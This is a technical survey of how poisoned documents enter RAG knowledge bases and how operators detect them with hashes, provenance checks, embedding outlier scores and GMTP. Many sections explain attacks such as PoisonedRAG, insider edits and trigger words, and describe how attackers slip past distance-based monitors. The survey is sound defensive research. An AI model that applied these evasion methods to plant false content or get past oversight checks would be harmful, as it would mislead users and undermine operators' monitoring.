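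They recommend delaying each Wikipedia snapshot and then applying corrections from trusted moderators. With a one-day delay, 90% of vandalism would be corrected in time, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. A RAG operator who copies public pages could likewise wait a day before approving and hashing a new version. This would work only for pages that somebody watches, and would do little against subtle errors that look right to the editors.

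### Web pages that change for honest reasons

Hashes do prevent the other attack in the same study. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. Some of the domains have expired by then, so an attacker can buy them and serve different images from the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. A RAG system that regularly re-fetches pages from a list of addresses has the same weakness.

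If the dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match. That stops the attack completely but has a high price. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images of one dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, with what they downloaded from the same addresses five years later:

| Images in Conceptual Captions 3M | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset, downloaded in 2018 | 3.3 million |
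| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online, with the original hash | 1.1 million |
| Online, with a different hash | 1.8 million |

The hash check would have discarded 62% of the images that were still online. As far as Carlini and colleagues could tell, hardly any of the changes were hostile. In a separate search for signs of the attack, they looked for websites in this dataset that had changed both their images and their owner. One now belonged to a domain-name trader who served advertisements. Comparing hashes turned up two more, but in both cases the original owner had only re-encoded the images. They also searched LAION-400M, for which they had embeddings but no original files, and counted 183 million images whose embeddings had changed noticeably within nine months. In a sample of a few thousand websites, none of the changes appeared malicious.

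These were images, which hosts often resize or compress. Text pages may behave differently. A hash of a page's raw code would change with every new advertisement or date, whereas a hash of the extracted article might stay the same for years. A RAG operator also normally keeps a copy of each page and, when the hash changes, can keep answering from the old copy until someone has reviewed the new page. A changed hash therefore leads to extra staff work and outdated answers rather than a lost document.

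One compromise is a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defence because an attacker can exploit this tolerance to craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Two older datasets of faces came with cryptographic hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them, and one of those two scripts did so only if the user ran a separate step. The hashes did not protect anyone who used the other scripts. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes of their images, and the most widely used download tool gained an option to check them.

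### Provenance checks in RAG systems

RAGShield, a single-author preprint from April 2026, applies hashes and signatures directly to a RAG corpus. It checks each document's provenance on arrival and compares its content with documents already in the corpus, looking for contradictions, unsupported claims and numbers that are too far off. The first version of the preprint tests the design with 500 passages from Natural Questions, 63 attack documents and 200 questions, against six kinds of attacker. These are the attack success rates for five of them:

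| Attacker | No defence | Provenance check alone | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forger of provenance records | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who adds documents | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who adapts to the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | not given | not given | 17.5% |

The provenance check completely stopped the outsider and the forger, but it stopped none of the insiders who added documents, because their documents had valid provenance. The comparison with other documents stopped those insiders. The 17.5% comes from a test in which an insider replaced 20 existing passages, changing one number in each, for example 1788 to 1789. RAGShield missed every replacement because it inspected new documents and used the existing ones as its trusted baseline. The old and new passages also had almost identical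 embeddings, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9964.

The preprint proposes hash pinning. The operator records a hash for every document when the system goes live, checks the corpus against these hashes, and requires a new approval before any document can change. The preprint also recommends regular comparison with the authoritative source. Even changing 1788 to 1789 changes a document's hash, so pinning would catch all 20 edits, provided the insider cannot update the pinned hashes or approve the edit alone. The preprint does not test hash pinning, and the method hardly needs a test because the case for it rests on the properties of SHA-256. But tests are needed to show how many legitimate updates reviewers would have to approve and how carefully they would read them.

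The zeros in the table may overstate how well RAGShield works. With no successes in 200 questions, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The test was also mild, because the attacks succeeded on at most 13% of questions even without a defence, whereas PoisonedRAG reached 97% on the same question set. The false positive rate was also zero, and both rates stayed at zero when the author varied the detection thresholds widely, which suggests that the test documents were unusually easy to tell apart. The attack success rate rose to 5.7% when 5% of the baseline corpus was already poisoned, and to 12.9% when 10% was. RAGShield also needs publishers to sign their documents, but most government documents have no such signatures, according to the preprint. The preprint's later version is essentially a different paper, about checking the figures in a text, so none of these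 results should be credited to it.

A master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, is more informative about the effect of provenance on its own. It tests a system that answers questions about British building regulations. One of its defences keeps a list of the official documents and their hashes. It adds two points to the ranking score of every chunk from a listed document with a matching hash and subtracts one from the score of every chunk it cannot trace to the list. The score also reflects similarity and signs of unusual text, but the three-point difference was enough to push the planted chunks out of the results.

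With this filter, the attack success rate fell from 15.7% to 2.3%. The system did not refuse any of the attacked questions, and its accuracy on the other questions rose from 89.7% to 92.3%. The attacker only added documents, so the test did not cover edits to existing documents.

None of the planted chunks reached the model, so they did not cause the remaining 2.3%. The system, LightRAG, also has a language model read the documents during ingestion and write short descriptions of the things they mention and how these relate. The descriptions do not record which document they came from, and the filter does not check them. For two of the successful attacks, He captured what the model received and found the false claims in the descriptions. An operator who uses summaries or other derived text would have to block unapproved documents before ingestion or record the sources of every derived passage.

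The same gap hid a drawback of the filter. He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the regulations without putting it on the list, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The filter removed all of the amendment's chunks, as it would remove a forgery's. The system still answered 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and 3 when it was absent from the corpus, because the amendment's wording also reached the model through the descriptions. With that route closed, the filter would probably have kept the new rules from the model until somebody added the amendment to the list.

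## How does embedding distance flag a new document?

A hash cannot show whether the customer's forum post is trustworthy, but the retailer can compare the post's embedding with a baseline of documents that somebody has checked. The ingestion program splits each new document into chunks and embeds them with the same model and settings as the baseline. It then scores how unusual each chunk's embedding is. If every score is below a threshold, the program adds the document to the corpus. Otherwise, it quarantines the document so that the chatbot cannot retrieve it until a person has read it.

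Xian and colleagues run their detector after collecting documents from public websites and before adding them to the corpus. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, instead check documents when the system retrieves them. Their corpus holds 60 rules for military drones and ground robots, and their program permanently deletes any rule it flags. This saves a reviewer's time, but a false alarm deletes a genuine rule without anyone reviewing it.

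### Five ways to score a chunk

The simplest score is the cosine distance from the new embedding to the centroid, the average of all the baseline embeddings. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, a single-author preprint, uses it to look for documents that deviate from the rest of a corpus:

d(x) = 1 − cos(x, c), where c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Here x is the new embedding and x₁ to xₙ are the baseline embeddings. The operator should scale the baseline vectors to the same length before averaging them, or longer vectors will have more influence on the centroid. The check takes only one comparison per chunk, but it assumes that the embeddings of harmless documents cluster around a single point.

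The nearest-neighbour score does not depend on that assumption. It is the distance from the new chunk to the k-th closest chunk in the baseline, or the average distance to the k closest. This k is separate from the number of chunks the system retrieves. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) describes both versions as ways to recognise users' questions that fall outside a RAG system's subject. With k = 1, a single odd document in the baseline makes others like it look normal. A large k raises the scores of new chunks on subjects with few baseline chunks. If the baseline has three chunks about gift vouchers and k is 5, every new chunk about vouchers will look unusual.

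Both scores treat all directions alike, although harmless documents usually vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

μ is the baseline's mean, and Σ is its covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. Suppose the baseline has a standard deviation of 0.20 in one direction and 0.05 in another, with no correlation between them. A deviation of 0.10 counts as half a standard deviation in the first direction but as two in the second.

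The difficulty lies in estimating Σ. For embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, the matrix has 295,296 separate values. With 768 baseline chunks or fewer it has no inverse, and with somewhat more the inverse is unstable. Xian and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance S with a matrix in which every direction varies equally:

Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (tr(S) / d) I

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr(S) is the total variance, I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by cross-validation. As β approaches 1, the score ranks documents in almost the same order as plain distance from the mean. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025), which applies the same distance to product inspection, saves memory and computation by using 500 randomly chosen dimensions.

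A given distance can also mean different things in different parts of a corpus. Refund policies read much alike, while forum posts vary widely. The local outlier factor, from Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, compares the density around a document with the density around its neighbours:

LOF(x) = average density around the k nearest neighbours of x / density around x

Density is roughly one divided by the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. If a chunk lies 0.3 from its neighbours and those neighbours lie 0.1 from their own, the chunk's factor is about 3. If the neighbours also lie 0.3 from their own, its factor is about 1, which is normal.

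*Isolation-based anomaly detection* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2012) describes Isolation Forest, which finds unusual documents by random splitting rather than by distance or density. The program takes a random sample of documents, picks one embedding dimension at random, and splits the sample at a random value in that dimension. It keeps splitting the parts this way until each document is alone or a limit is reached, then repeats the process with other samples. Unusual documents tend to end up alone after fewer splits. In an example from University of Bucharest lecture slides, a normal point takes 12 splits to isolate and an anomaly takes 4. Because each split uses only one dimension, the method may miss a text embedding that has ordinary values in every dimension but points in an unusual direction overall.

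### Why one centroid fails for two topics

Suppose half of the retailer's baseline is about returns and half is about delivery. In a simplified two-number embedding, all the returns documents have the vector (1, 0), at 0 degrees, and all the delivery documents have the vector (0, 1), at 90 degrees. The centroid is (0.5, 0.5), at 45 degrees, so every harmless document is at a distance of 1 − cos 45° = 0.293 from it. Now suppose a stray document arrives at 45 degrees.

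| Document | Distance to the centroid | Distance to the nearest topic |
|---|---|---|
| Returns, 0 degrees | 0.293 | 0 |
| Delivery, 90 degrees | 0.293 | 0 |
| Stray, 45 degrees | 0 | 0.293 |

The stray document looks like the most typical one in the corpus when measured by distance to the centroid, although nothing in the baseline resembles it. Any threshold on that distance that catches the stray document also flags every harmless one. Distance to the nearest topic and the nearest-neighbour score both rank the stray document as more unusual than the harmless ones. The Mahalanobis distance does the same when the shrinkage β is below about 0.29, but reverses the order when β is larger.

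Topics of unequal size cause a different error. If 90 baseline documents are about returns and 10 are about delivery, the centroid lies 6 degrees from the returns documents. The returns documents score 0.006, while the delivery documents score 0.89, far more than the stray document's 0.22. The monitor would quarantine every harmless delivery document before it flagged the stray one.

Solanki and colleagues describe a real counterpart. Their rules fall into three categories: workflow, rules of engagement, and the capabilities of each machine. The planted rules mix vocabulary from all three, so that the system retrieves them for many different commands, and this places them about equally far from each category. Among the ordinary detectors they tried, the local outlier factor missed all 24 planted rules. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the genuine rules, found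 all 24 with one false alarm. Solanki and colleagues combine it with a second detector, which finds the distance from a rule to the nearest member of each category and takes the difference between the largest and smallest of these distances:

spread(x) = max_c d(x, c) − min_c d(x, c)

Here d(x, c) is the cosine distance from x to the closest member of category c. In the two-topic example, a harmless document has a spread of 1 and the stray document has a spread of 0. In the actual test, all the genuine rules had spreads above 0.20 and all the planted ones had spreads below 0.15, so a threshold of 0.17 separated them.

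That result probably overstates how well the method works. The genuine rules in the test were the same 60 that formed the baseline. The formula counts each of them as its own nearest neighbour at distance 0, which increases the rule's spread. The test included no new genuine rules, which would not have this advantage. A genuine overview that covers all three categories could also have a low spread.

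For a corpus without ready-made categories, clustering can supply the topics. *MirGuard* (2025) does this to detect intrusions in records of computer activity. It groups the harmless embeddings into clusters, measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centroid, and divides that by the average such distance in the harmless data:

score(x) = min_j ‖x − c_j‖ / D_mean

A score of 2 means the item is twice as far from its nearest centroid as the average harmless item. A RAG operator could calculate D_mean separately for each topic, since refund policies probably lie closer together than forum posts.

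The operator can also keep a separate baseline for each source. Text written like a forum post is normal on a forum but suspicious in the legal team's folder. However, splitting the corpus by source leaves fewer documents per baseline, which makes the covariance harder to estimate and the threshold less reliable.

### Where to set the threshold

One common rule sets the threshold T from the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores of harmless documents:

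T = m + z × s

If harmless documents have an average distance of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, z = 3 gives a threshold of 0.35. If the distances are normally distributed, about one harmless document in 740 would exceed it. Distances often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, because they cannot fall below zero but can be large, so more false alarms are likely. *CleanBase* (2026) reports that similarities between random pairs of harmless Wikipedia passages roughly follow a normal distribution, but distances to a centroid or a nearest neighbour may not.

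Setting the threshold at a percentile avoids assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. The operator scores a set of harmless documents and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile, so that about 5% of them exceed it. Estimating an extreme percentile reliably takes many documents, because the 99th percentile of 100 scores depends on only the top one or two.

The operator should hold these documents out of the centroid and covariance calculations, because documents look more normal when compared with a baseline they helped to form. The effect can be very large for the Mahalanobis distance. With 1,000 normally distributed embeddings of 768 numbers and no shrinkage, the average squared distance from their own mean is about 767. New harmless documents from the same distribution would average about 3,300, so a threshold based on the baseline's own scores would flag practically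 all of them. Shrinkage narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Xian and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the baseline's own scores, so the false positive rate on new documents could well be higher than 5%.

Both rules fix how many harmless documents the reviewer will see, but neither determines recall, because the number of poisoned documents above the threshold depends on the attack. Solanki and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated known poisoned documents from harmless ones, placing it at 0.17, in the gap between the two groups. An operator who has never seen the attack cannot do that. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* makes the same objection to inspection software, arguing that accuracy figures optimised after the fact are unsuitable for validated production systems.

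The workload also grows with the number of chunks. If the monitor flags 5% of harmless chunks and holds back any document with at least one flagged chunk, a harmless four-chunk refund policy has about a 19% chance of being held back if the chunks are independent. Chunks of one document usually resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. For long documents, the operator can set a lower false-alarm rate per chunk or calculate the threshold from whole documents.

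### Long and short chunks

A long chunk often covers several subjects, and its embedding tends to lie between theirs. In the two-topic example, a harmless chunk that is half about returns and half about delivery could land near 45 degrees. Very short chunks, such as a heading or a stray table row, may lie far from everything else because they contain little meaning. If the baseline consists of 800-token chunks, a harmless 40-token notice may look unusual only because of its length.

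A long chunk can also hide a false claim. A false sentence of ten tokens makes up just over 1% of an 800-token chunk and may barely move its embedding, but it makes up a quarter of a 40-token chunk. Smaller chunks therefore make such an insertion easier to detect, but they produce noisier scores.

The embedding model also matters. Xian and colleagues found that Contriever, a general-purpose model, gives longer texts longer vectors, but they did not see this with MedCPT, a biomedical one. This may explain why a filter on vector length worked with Contriever in their tests but failed otherwise. Such a filter could simply be detecting a difference in word count, which an attacker can easily change. Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances also depend on vector length unless the operator first scales the vectors to equal length, whereas cosine distance ignores it. Comparing each chunk with baseline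 chunks of similar length removes most of these false signals.

### Too far or too close

A planted text has to lie near a likely question to be retrieved, and relevant harmless documents lie in the same area, so the monitor described so far, which treats distance as a sign of trouble, may miss it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* that a simple classifier using only embeddings is likely to confuse planted texts with harmless ones.

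Some planted texts are still detectable because they are closer to the question than genuine documents are. Xian and colleagues measured the angle between medical questions and the five textbook passages that best matched each one. With Contriever, the angle averaged about 70 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.66. With MedCPT, the averages ranged from 41 to 53 degrees, or about 0.25 to 0.40 in cosine distance. A planted document that begins with the question can be much closer.

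A monitor can look for this if the operator has a list of likely questions, perhaps from the chatbot's logs. It measures how far each new chunk is from the closest question and compares that with the distances for trusted chunks. Suppose 99% of trusted chunks are at least 0.10 from the closest question. In the first example, the refund policy was 0.20 from the question about sending something back, and the planted forum post was 0.08 from it, so a lower limit of 0.10 would hold back the post. The monitor would then have two limits, one for documents too far from the baseline and one for those too close to a question.

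The lower limit can raise false alarms on pages of frequently asked questions, which lie very close to customers' questions because they repeat them. The operator could give such pages their own baseline, but then an attacker could write in the same format. The limit also doesn't protect questions missing from the list.

Xian and colleagues detect a planted document's excessive closeness to a question indirectly, by measuring its Mahalanobis distance from clean documents associated with the questions they want to protect. A planted document lies nearly at right angles to these clean documents, so being too close to the question puts it too far from them in a direction in which they vary little. The Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to such directions. The method needs a set of clean documents for the protected questions, which is more realistic for a medical reference service than for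 a chatbot that people can ask anything.

An attacker who knows about the lower limit can place a planted text a little further from the question. To be retrieved, the text only has to be closer to the question than the last genuine chunk in the top k. In the first example, with k = 2, the refund policy lay 0.20 from the question and the delivery page 0.62. A planted text at 0.30 would enter the results while lying further from the question than the refund policy. The attacker loses some influence because the model also receives the refund policy.

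The rules planted by Solanki and colleagues had similarly small margins. For the command to secure all the gates, the planted rule had a similarity of 0.844, against 0.832 for the best genuine rule. For a command about an unknown vehicle, the planted rule ranked third, behind two genuine rules. No sensible lower limit would have caught the planted rule in either case. The detector relies on the same geometry that the attacker optimises, as *TriShieldRAG* notes about a defence based on clustering.

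### When the baseline already contains poison

All of these scores depend on a clean baseline. An operator who installs a monitor on an existing corpus might use the whole corpus as the baseline, including anything an attacker has already planted. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) distinguishes fixed defences, which define normal independently of the poisoned data, from data-dependent ones, which calculate it from clean and poisoned data together. An attacker can use planted data to shift the boundary of what a data-dependent defence counts as normal.

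The centroid moves towards the poisoned documents, which makes them look less unusual. Statisticians call this masking. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) counters it with a trimmed centroid. The program calculates the centroid, leaves out the share τ of documents farthest from it, and recalculates the centroid from the rest. It repeats these steps, measuring all the documents again each time, until the centroid stops moving. The share τ must be at least the largest expected share of outliers.

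In the earlier corpus, with 90 documents at 0 degrees and 10 at 90 degrees, trimming 10% moves the centroid back to exactly 0 degrees and raises the score of the 10 from 0.89 to 1. This helps if the 10 are poisoned, but if they are the retailer's legitimate delivery pages, it makes them look even more suspicious. The embeddings alone can't distinguish these cases. Trimming within each topic would spare the delivery pages, but it would also accept 10 poisoned documents as a topic of their own.

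How much damage a few planted documents do depends on the score. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied this for data used to train classifiers, such as spam filters. A centroid hardly moves when the attacker controls 3% of the data or less. In the two-number example, even if that 3% lay at a right angle to everything else, the centroid would turn by less than 2 degrees. Nearest-neighbour scores are much easier to manipulate, because planted points that lie together count as each other's neighbours. With k = 5, as in the paper's experiments, six nearly identical texts are enough, since each then has five close neighbours. PoisonedRAG usually plants five texts per question, which is one too few. The method works only if the monitor compares new documents with each other, rather than solely with a fixed, trusted baseline.

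The centroid's stability did not make it safe, however. Koh and colleagues designed attacks whose points stayed within the limits of five detectors, including centroid and nearest-neighbour ones, and raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data. Their attacker knew the training data and the defence, and aimed to damage a classifier rather than change a RAG system's answer. The result still matters to RAG operators because it shows that poisoned data need not look anomalous.

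Liu and colleagues report that building each Isolation Forest tree from a small random sample reduces both masking, in which outliers make each other look normal, and the opposite error, in which outliers make normal points look unusual. A small sample often contains few or none of the planted documents, so they are less likely to mask each other.

A clean baseline can also become contaminated if the monitor adds every document it accepts. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses an attacker who repeatedly submits points just inside the distance limit, each of which moves the centroid a little further. Suppose the attacker supplies all the new data and the baseline starts with 1,000 points. If the baseline keeps every point, moving the centroid by three times the distance limit takes about 19,000 new points. If it drops an old point for each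 new one, the same move takes 3,000.

The safest baseline is therefore a fixed set of documents that a person has read and approved, with a stored hash for each so that nobody can replace them unnoticed. Reading a few hundred documents is feasible even when reading the whole corpus is not. But a small baseline may leave out some of the corpus's legitimate subjects, and the monitor will flag new documents on those subjects as suspicious.

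## How many poisoned documents do outlier scores catch?

The most widely repeated figure is that checking embeddings at ingestion cuts the success rate of a poisoning attack from 95% to 20%, but it comes from a test on a corpus of five documents. *How to Secure RAG APIs* (Innocent, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells API testing software, credits the 95% to "research from security labs" and calls embedding checks the most effective defence. daily.dev, a site that summarises articles for programmers, gives the same two numbers. Neither source mentions the size of the corpus.

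The person who ran the test, aminerj, describes it in *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a Hacker News discussion thread. It ran on a single computer with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The attack added three false documents about a company's finances, bringing the corpus to eight documents. aminerj calls the 95% a best case for the attacker and expects that a larger corpus would require proportionally more planted documents. The PoisonedRAG results of Zou and colleagues suggest otherwise, since five planted texts per question worked about as well among 21 million passages as among 2.7 million.

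Five genuine documents are too few to estimate a covariance matrix or a percentile. With so few, the false positive rate can only be measured in steps of 20 percentage points. The 95%-to-20% claim therefore shows that the check worked in one small demonstration, but not how it would perform on a real corpus.

The claim is also now applied to a different method. aminerj describes looking for several documents that arrive together, lie close to one another in embedding space and refer to each other. Innocent illustrates the same figure with Isolation Forest, which looks for documents that are easy to separate from the rest. Three near-identical texts could trigger aminerj's check but pass Isolation Forest.

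### Two corpora with very different results

Thornton tested distance to the centroid on two much larger corpora. One contained 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. The other contained 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Thornton embedded both with the same OpenAI model, so the difference in results comes from the documents.

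The attack plants documents in pairs. One reads mostly like ordinary advice, such as how to restore access after an outage. The other is on a similar topic but also contains harmful instructions. Thornton counts an attack as successful if the target question retrieves both documents, but harmless questions retrieve them less than 30% of the time.

The detection results use F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

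F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the same as twice the number of poisoned documents found, divided by the number flagged plus the number poisoned. In the first section's example, the detector flagged 65 documents and found 16 of the 20 poisoned ones, so its F1 is 32/85, or 0.38. A perfect detector scores 1. These are the best F1 values from Thornton's test:

| Score | Wikipedia articles | Security posts |
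|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Rarity of the words | 0.400 | 0.010 |

An F1 of 0.014 is close to useless because, at any recall in the range Thornton reports, a reviewer would read about 140 flagged documents for each poisoned one.

The second score ignores embeddings and measures how rare a document's words are in the corpus:

rarity(d) = average of ln(N / n(w)) over the words w in d

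N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n(w) is the number that contain the word w. Suppose "exfiltration", the theft of data from a network, appears in one of every 10,000 Wikipedia articles and one of every 20 posts on a security site. The word has a weight of ln 10,000 = 9.2 on Wikipedia and ln 20 = 3.0 on the security site. A word in every document has a weight of 0.

Thornton uses this to explain the gap between the corpora. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but are common in security writing. Centroid distance probably has the same problem, because a text about getting past a login is much more like the average security post than the average encyclopedia article. The retailer faces a similar problem. A false refund notice uses the same words and covers the same subject as the genuine ones, so neither score can easily distinguish it.

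On Wikipedia, the word-rarity score found every poisoned document at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it raised 97 false alarms. F1, like precision, depends on the share of documents that are poisoned, so an F1 from a corpus of nearly 100,000 documents is not comparable with one from a test in which half the documents are poisoned.

### How few attacks the figures rest on

Thornton ran nine attacks on each corpus, with three trials for each of three scenarios, and labels the detection results exploratory. Thornton does not state how many poisoned documents the F1 scores are based on. All the reported recall values are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six. If there were six, a detector that flagged five documents, one of them poisoned, would have an F1 of 2/11, or 0.182, the same as the centroid's result on Wikipedia. If two of the five had been poisoned, the score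 would have doubled.

Two of the results also conflict. On the security posts, the word-rarity score found two thirds of the poisoned documents with 68 false alarms. If there were six poisoned documents, that would give an F1 of about 0.10, ten times the "best" value of 0.010, and if there were more, the discrepancy would be larger. The drop from Wikipedia to the security posts is plausible and has a good explanation, but its exact size is unreliable.

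Most of these attacks also failed by Thornton's own standard. One of nine succeeded on the security posts and none on Wikipedia, where harmless questions also retrieved the planted documents. On both corpora, the best detector in the comparison used the questions that retrieve a document rather than the position of its embedding.

In their master's thesis, *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, Källman and Sjödahl (2026) also tested outlier scores on stored documents. They planted hate speech and prompt injections, which are texts that try to give the language model new instructions, in a collection of Swedish government and municipal documents for a public-sector assistant. They then compared two outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and HDBSCAN (a clustering method that leaves isolated points outside every cluster), with classifiers that check each document's text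 for hate speech and prompt injections.

The classifiers alone gave the best result, an F1 of 0.592 for prompt injections in Swedish government documents. Running the outlier detectors first and passing only some of the text to the classifiers saved time but lowered detection, which suggests that the first stage let some planted texts through. Hate speech in a government document should be easy for an outlier score to catch. The classifiers detect only the kinds of content they were trained to find, so a polite sentence with the wrong refund period would pass both classifiers.

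### Detection when the operator knows the questions

Xian and colleagues report much higher detection rates in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their detector measures a document's Mahalanobis distance from trusted documents about the protected questions. This can pick out a planted document because planted documents differ from genuine ones mainly along the question's direction in embedding space.

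Xian and colleagues tested the detector on planted documents in the three medical corpora and compared it with a check on the length of the embedding vector:

| Embedding model | Mahalanobis distance | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| MedCPT (biomedical) | over 98% | under 50% |
| SPECTER (scientific) | over 98% | under 50% |
| Contriever (general) | over 95% | over 95% |

The percentages are recall. The detector also removed more than 95% of PoisonedRAG texts. Its recall depends only a little on the amount of shrinkage. It was 99% with β at 0.001 and 95–98% with β at 0.2.

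These rates are hard to apply elsewhere. The operator needs clean documents for every protected question, and the test protected the same questions that were attacked. The retailer could collect clean documents for its fifty most common questions, but an attacker could then target a different one. Many of the planted documents were also easier to detect than a medical text with one wrong dose would be, because they joined a medical question to something unrelated, such as a student's contact details or an invented Dutch holiday custom.

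The third difficulty is false alarms. Even if harmless new documents exceeded the threshold only 5% of the time, as the trusted ones do, the detector would flag about 15,000 of the 301,000 documents in StatPearls. A harmless article on a subject outside the protected questions may also lie far from the trusted documents.

### Scores that work only on retrieved passages

Some outlier scores are computed at query time by comparing the retrieved passages with each other. The local Mahalanobis distance measures how far a passage lies from its neighbours, allowing for how those neighbours vary. Spectral analysis links similar passages in a graph and looks for unusual patterns in the links.

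Against PoisonCraft, an attack that optimises the wording of its texts, local Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.8789 on Natural Questions and 0.8007 on HotpotQA. Spectral analysis did best against PoisonedRAG, with an AUROC of 0.7979 on Natural Questions. A plausible explanation is that a distance score can pick out a single odd text, whereas PoisonedRAG plants several similar ones. These can make each other look normal but form a recognisable group in a graph.

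At an AUROC near 0.88, an operator who has time to review only a few false alarms would still miss many poisoned documents. If the scores of poisoned and harmless passages both followed normal distributions with the same spread, recall at a 5% false positive rate would be about 50%. For an AUROC of 0.80, it would be about 32%.

These results do not apply to a check at ingestion, where the monitor can compare each new document with thousands of trusted ones and few new documents are likely to be poisoned. After retrieval, it has only a handful of passages, and the attacker may have supplied most of them. In PoisonedRAG's tests on Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, so a remaining genuine passage could be the outlier. A detector with the same error rates would also have higher precision after retrieval than at ingestion, because a larger share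 of the passages is poisoned.

At ingestion, a program can quarantine a new document for a day while somebody reads it, but at retrieval it has to accept or reject a passage while the customer waits. Scoring only at retrieval also leaves a poisoned document unscored until a question retrieves it. The advantage of scoring at retrieval is that the monitor has the user's question, so the operator doesn't have to guess which questions to protect.

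### Looking at the words that cause the match

Kim and colleagues object that embeddings alone do not separate poisoned documents from relevant ones. To support this, they plot 100 questions from MS MARCO with the five best-matching clean and poisoned documents for each.

The plot shows only two of the embedding's hundreds of directions, so documents that overlap in the plot may still be separable in other directions. Xian and colleagues separate most PoisonedRAG texts from clean ones using embeddings, but they need trusted documents about the same questions. The objection is strongest for an operator who has no such documents.

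Kim and colleagues propose an alternative called Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP). Many attacks add odd words to a text to raise its similarity to a question, so GMTP first finds the words that contribute most to the match and then checks whether they make sense in context.

For each token t in a retrieved document, the program calculates how strongly a small change in the token's own vector would change the similarity between question and document:

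g(t) = ‖∂ similarity(question, document) / ∂e(t)‖

Here e(t) is the vector that represents the token inside the embedding model. The program keeps up to ten tokens with the highest values above the document's average. It then hides each of these tokens in turn and uses BERT, a small language model that can fill gaps in a text, to estimate how probable the original token is. In "Customers may return [gap] within 30 days", BERT would give a fairly high probability to "goods" but almost none to a stray word that an attacker had inserted only to make the document match a question.

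Finally, the program averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the document if this average is below a threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at one tenth of the mean for documents relevant to 1,000 questions. In their tests, relevant documents had average probabilities of 14–34%, and poisoned ones had at most 0.06%.

They tested GMTP on 200 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with the top ten passages for each question. With the embedding model DPR, it removed 99.9–100% of the poisoned documents that the system retrieved. For PoisonedRAG, the attack success rate with Llama 2 fell as follows:

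| Question set | No defence | GMTP |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| HotpotQA | 89.5% | 7.5% |
| MS MARCO | 72.5% | 4.5% |

Since almost no planted text remained, the model probably reached most of the remaining false answers without the attacker's help.

GMTP also did well against attacks activated by a trigger word, here "iPhone". One of these, AdvDecoding, uses a language model to choose words that read naturally. A perplexity filter removed only 21–62% of its texts, while GMTP removed all of them. But each trigger attack planted only five documents, compared with 1,000 per question set for PoisonedRAG. A check on vector length removed almost none of the PoisonedRAG texts with DPR. It did well with Contriever, as Xian and colleagues also found.

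Kim and colleagues give no false positive rate, but their retrieval results show that GMTP also removes useful documents. They measure retrieval quality with nDCG@10, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the ten results. On MS MARCO without any attack, GMTP lowered it from 0.171 to between 0.114 and 0.132, a loss of roughly a quarter to a third. Genuine documents sometimes depend on rare words to match a question too. For example, a product page may match because of its model number, which BERT would struggle to predict.

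The method also needs access to the embedding model's internals to calculate the gradients. Operators who run an open model have this access, but those who use a commercial embedding service that returns only vectors do not.

### The tests side by side

| Score | Attack | Corpus | Stage | Result | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | Paired documents | Wikipedia; security posts | Stored documents | F1 0.182; 0.014 | Not given |
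| Word rarity | Paired documents | Wikipedia; security posts | Stored documents | Recall 100%; 67% | 0.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance from trusted documents | Question joined to other content | Three medical corpora | Ingestion | Recall over 95% or 98%, depending on the model | 5% of trusted documents |
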